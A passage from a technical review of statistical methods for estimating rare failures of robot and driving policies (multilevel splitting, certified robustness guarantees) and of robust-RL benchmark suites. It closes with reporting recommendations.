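These rates are meaningful only if the simulated drivers behave like real ones. If real drivers brake hard more often, the true rate could be higher than any of these estimates. The dangerous runs would still show an engineer which situations to fix.

As in training, importance sampling can miss a danger that has not yet appeared in any run. *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations* (2024) warns that learning where to sample is not guaranteed to converge, and that the resulting estimates can have unbounded error. It instead uses adaptive multilevel splitting, which reaches a rare event in stages. Suppose the tester runs 1,000 simulations, keeps the 100 that came closest to a crash, and restarts copies of them from their most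 dangerous moments with new random noise. If each stage keeps one run in ten, five stages reach an event with a probability of 1 in 100,000 after about 5,000 simulations. In the paper's tests on several traffic rules, splitting outperformed both ordinary and importance sampling.

Splitting works best when crashes result from a series of unlucky events. Each copied crossing has the same floor as the original, so if crashes happen only on icy floors, the first 1,000 runs must include some icy floors, or the method must also change the friction in the copies.

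### A guarantee for environments that nobody has sampled

The methods above estimate a failure rate when the tester can draw conditions from a known distribution. Schnitzer, Abate and Parker (2024), in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*, give a guarantee when the distribution is unknown. One of their examples is a drone that must reach a target without hitting obstacles, in wind that varies from day to day. The tester can fly on many days but doesn't know how likely each kind of wind is or exactly how the wind affects the drone.

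The method takes a set of environments drawn independently from the unknown distribution, recorded trajectories from each, and a required confidence level. It trains the policy on half of the environments and uses the other half for verification, which has to account for two layers of uncertainty.

The lower layer is the uncertainty about each sampled environment, which arises because the tester sees only a finite number of flights on a given day. The method turns the observed frequency of each transition into an interval that probably contains the true probability. It then computes the worst performance these intervals allow for the policy. In the experiments, this lower bound on performance was correct for any one environment with a probability of at least 99.99 percent.

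The upper layer of uncertainty concerns days on which nobody flew. Suppose the policy's performance is at least 0.71 on each of 300 verification days. If those 300 values were exact, the reasoning behind the 3/n rule would give 99 percent confidence that performance falls below 0.71 on at most 1.5 percent of all days. But the values are only probable lower bounds, and the chance that all 300 are correct is only guaranteed to be at least 97 percent, which is less than the required 99. Schnitzer and colleagues therefore allow for a few incorrect bounds, which raises the limit to 2.7 percent.

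With 99 percent confidence, the probability that the drone's policy performs worse than 0.71 on a new day is at most 2.7 percent. In a test on 1,000 new simulated days, it performed worse than 0.71 on 0.3 percent of them. In the other five test problems, performance fell below the guaranteed level in 0.2 to 0.5 percent of new environments. These rates are about what one would expect, since a new draw falls below the lowest of 300 earlier ones once in 301 times on average. The guarantee allows a higher rate because it must also hold for an unlucky sample.

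A designer can ignore the worst few verification environments to get a higher performance guarantee, but ignoring five raises the limit on the uncovered fraction to 5.2 percent, and ignoring ten raises it to 7.5 percent. With only 150 verification environments and none ignored, the limit is 5.5 percent.

For rare dangers, the guarantee's main weakness is the fraction of environments it leaves uncovered. If ice occurs on 1 percent of days, those days could all fall within the uncovered 2.7 percent, where the guarantee places no limit on how badly the policy performs. Even if the performance in every environment were known exactly, reducing the uncovered fraction to 1 percent would require 459 verification environments, and reducing it to 1 in 100,000 would require about 460,000. The guarantee also stops applying if the climate changes, because new days then come from a different distribution.

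On the other days, the guarantee still allows the drone to fail in up to 29 percent of flights, because the performance of 0.71 is its probability of reaching the target safely. The method also needs a lot of data from each environment. The experiments used up to a million trajectories per environment on problems with 7 to about 81,000 states, and collecting that many with a physical drone would be impractical. For a robot with continuous states, Schnitzer and colleagues suggest other statistical tests that produce a lower bound for each environment. The upper layer of the argument stays the same.

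### Benchmark suites

Benchmark suites address the simpler problem that researchers have tended to test each new method on their own tasks. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 60 tasks, including walking robots, robot arms and groups of cooperating agents. The suite can disturb what a policy observes, the reward it receives, the actions it takes or the physics of its environment. The disturbances can be random or adversarial and occur at every step or only occasionally.

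In one experiment, small random errors in the observations or actions of a simulated cheetah quickly lowered the returns of standard training algorithms, especially when the errors appeared only during testing. In another, errors that a language model chose for a four-legged robot's observations harmed performance more than random noise did.

Gu and colleagues usually measure performance in the environment where the policy will operate. They mention CVaR and worst-case return as alternatives but don't use them in their main comparisons. Their results therefore show which disturbances lower a policy's usual return, but not how it performs in rare settings. The two can be very different. When Curi and colleagues ran tests with disturbed actions, a non-robust method had a good average return but an extreme drop in its worst-case return.

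*RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024) reports both numbers. Its suite uses six simulated robots, parameter ranges based on those from the M2TD3 experiments, and a standard grid of test settings. The table shows results for five robots with three uncertain parameters each. Every score is an average over ten training runs, with five episodes per run in each setting.

| Robot | Worst: domain randomization | Worst: M2TD3 | Worst: RARL | Average: domain randomization | Average: M2TD3 | Average: RARL |
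| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ant | 20 | 2,320 | 960 | 7,500 | 5,580 | 4,650 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,210 | 2,030 | −210 | 6,170 | 4,000 | 210 |
| Hopper | 245 | 274 | 170 | 1,690 | 1,190 | 280 |
| HumanoidStandup | 64,900 | 71,900 | 67,800 | 111,000 | 110,000 | 105,000 |
| Walker | 1,320 | 2,210 | 360 | 4,610 | 4,310 | 2,490 |

Domain randomization has the highest average return on all five robots, and M2TD3 has the highest worst-case return on four. Someone who saw only the averages would choose domain randomization for the ant, even though its worst-case return there is close to zero. On all five robots, RARL has a higher worst-case return than a policy trained in a single setting, but its average is lower on three.

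M2TD3 and domain randomization differ in worst-case return by more than two combined standard errors only for the ant robot. On HumanoidStandup, M2TD3's worst-case return had a standard deviation of about 24,300 across training runs, more than three times its lead. Zouitine and colleagues acknowledge that the variation often prevents firm conclusions.

Worst-case scores also differ greatly between papers. M2TD3's worst-case return on the three-parameter ant task was 100 in the original experiments by Tanabe and colleagues, but 2,320 here. The original tests used 30 episodes per setting and these used five, but using fewer episodes should make the lowest average lower, not higher. Researchers should therefore run competing methods in the same software instead of copying scores from earlier papers.

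### What a study should report

To show that a policy handles rare settings, a study should report failures as counts, such as two falls in 3,000 episodes, because a few failures may barely change the mean return. It should give the number of different settings separately from the number of episodes, and describe the distribution or grid that produced the settings. The test settings should not have been used to train the policy or to choose between policies. The study should also report results separately for each training run, so that readers can see how often training produces a bad policy.

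A study should report the average return alongside these results, since a robot can avoid falls by barely moving. If every tested policy fails in some setting, the study should state whether any policy could have succeeded there. A study that searches for failures or uses importance sampling should also count the simulations used to learn where failures are likely.

Most importantly, the study needs separate results for each rare setting the designer already knows about. Suppose ice occurs on 1 percent of days, and the designer wants it to cause fewer than one crash in 100,000 crossings. The robot may then crash on at most one in 1,000 icy crossings. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 crossings without a crash on specially prepared icy floors are enough to support this limit, compared with 300,000 on floors drawn at random. The smaller test does not cover crashes on dry or damp floors, which need their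 own trials. It also relies on the estimate of how common ice is. If ice occurs on 3 percent of days, the same 3,000 crossings support a limit of only three crashes in 100,000.
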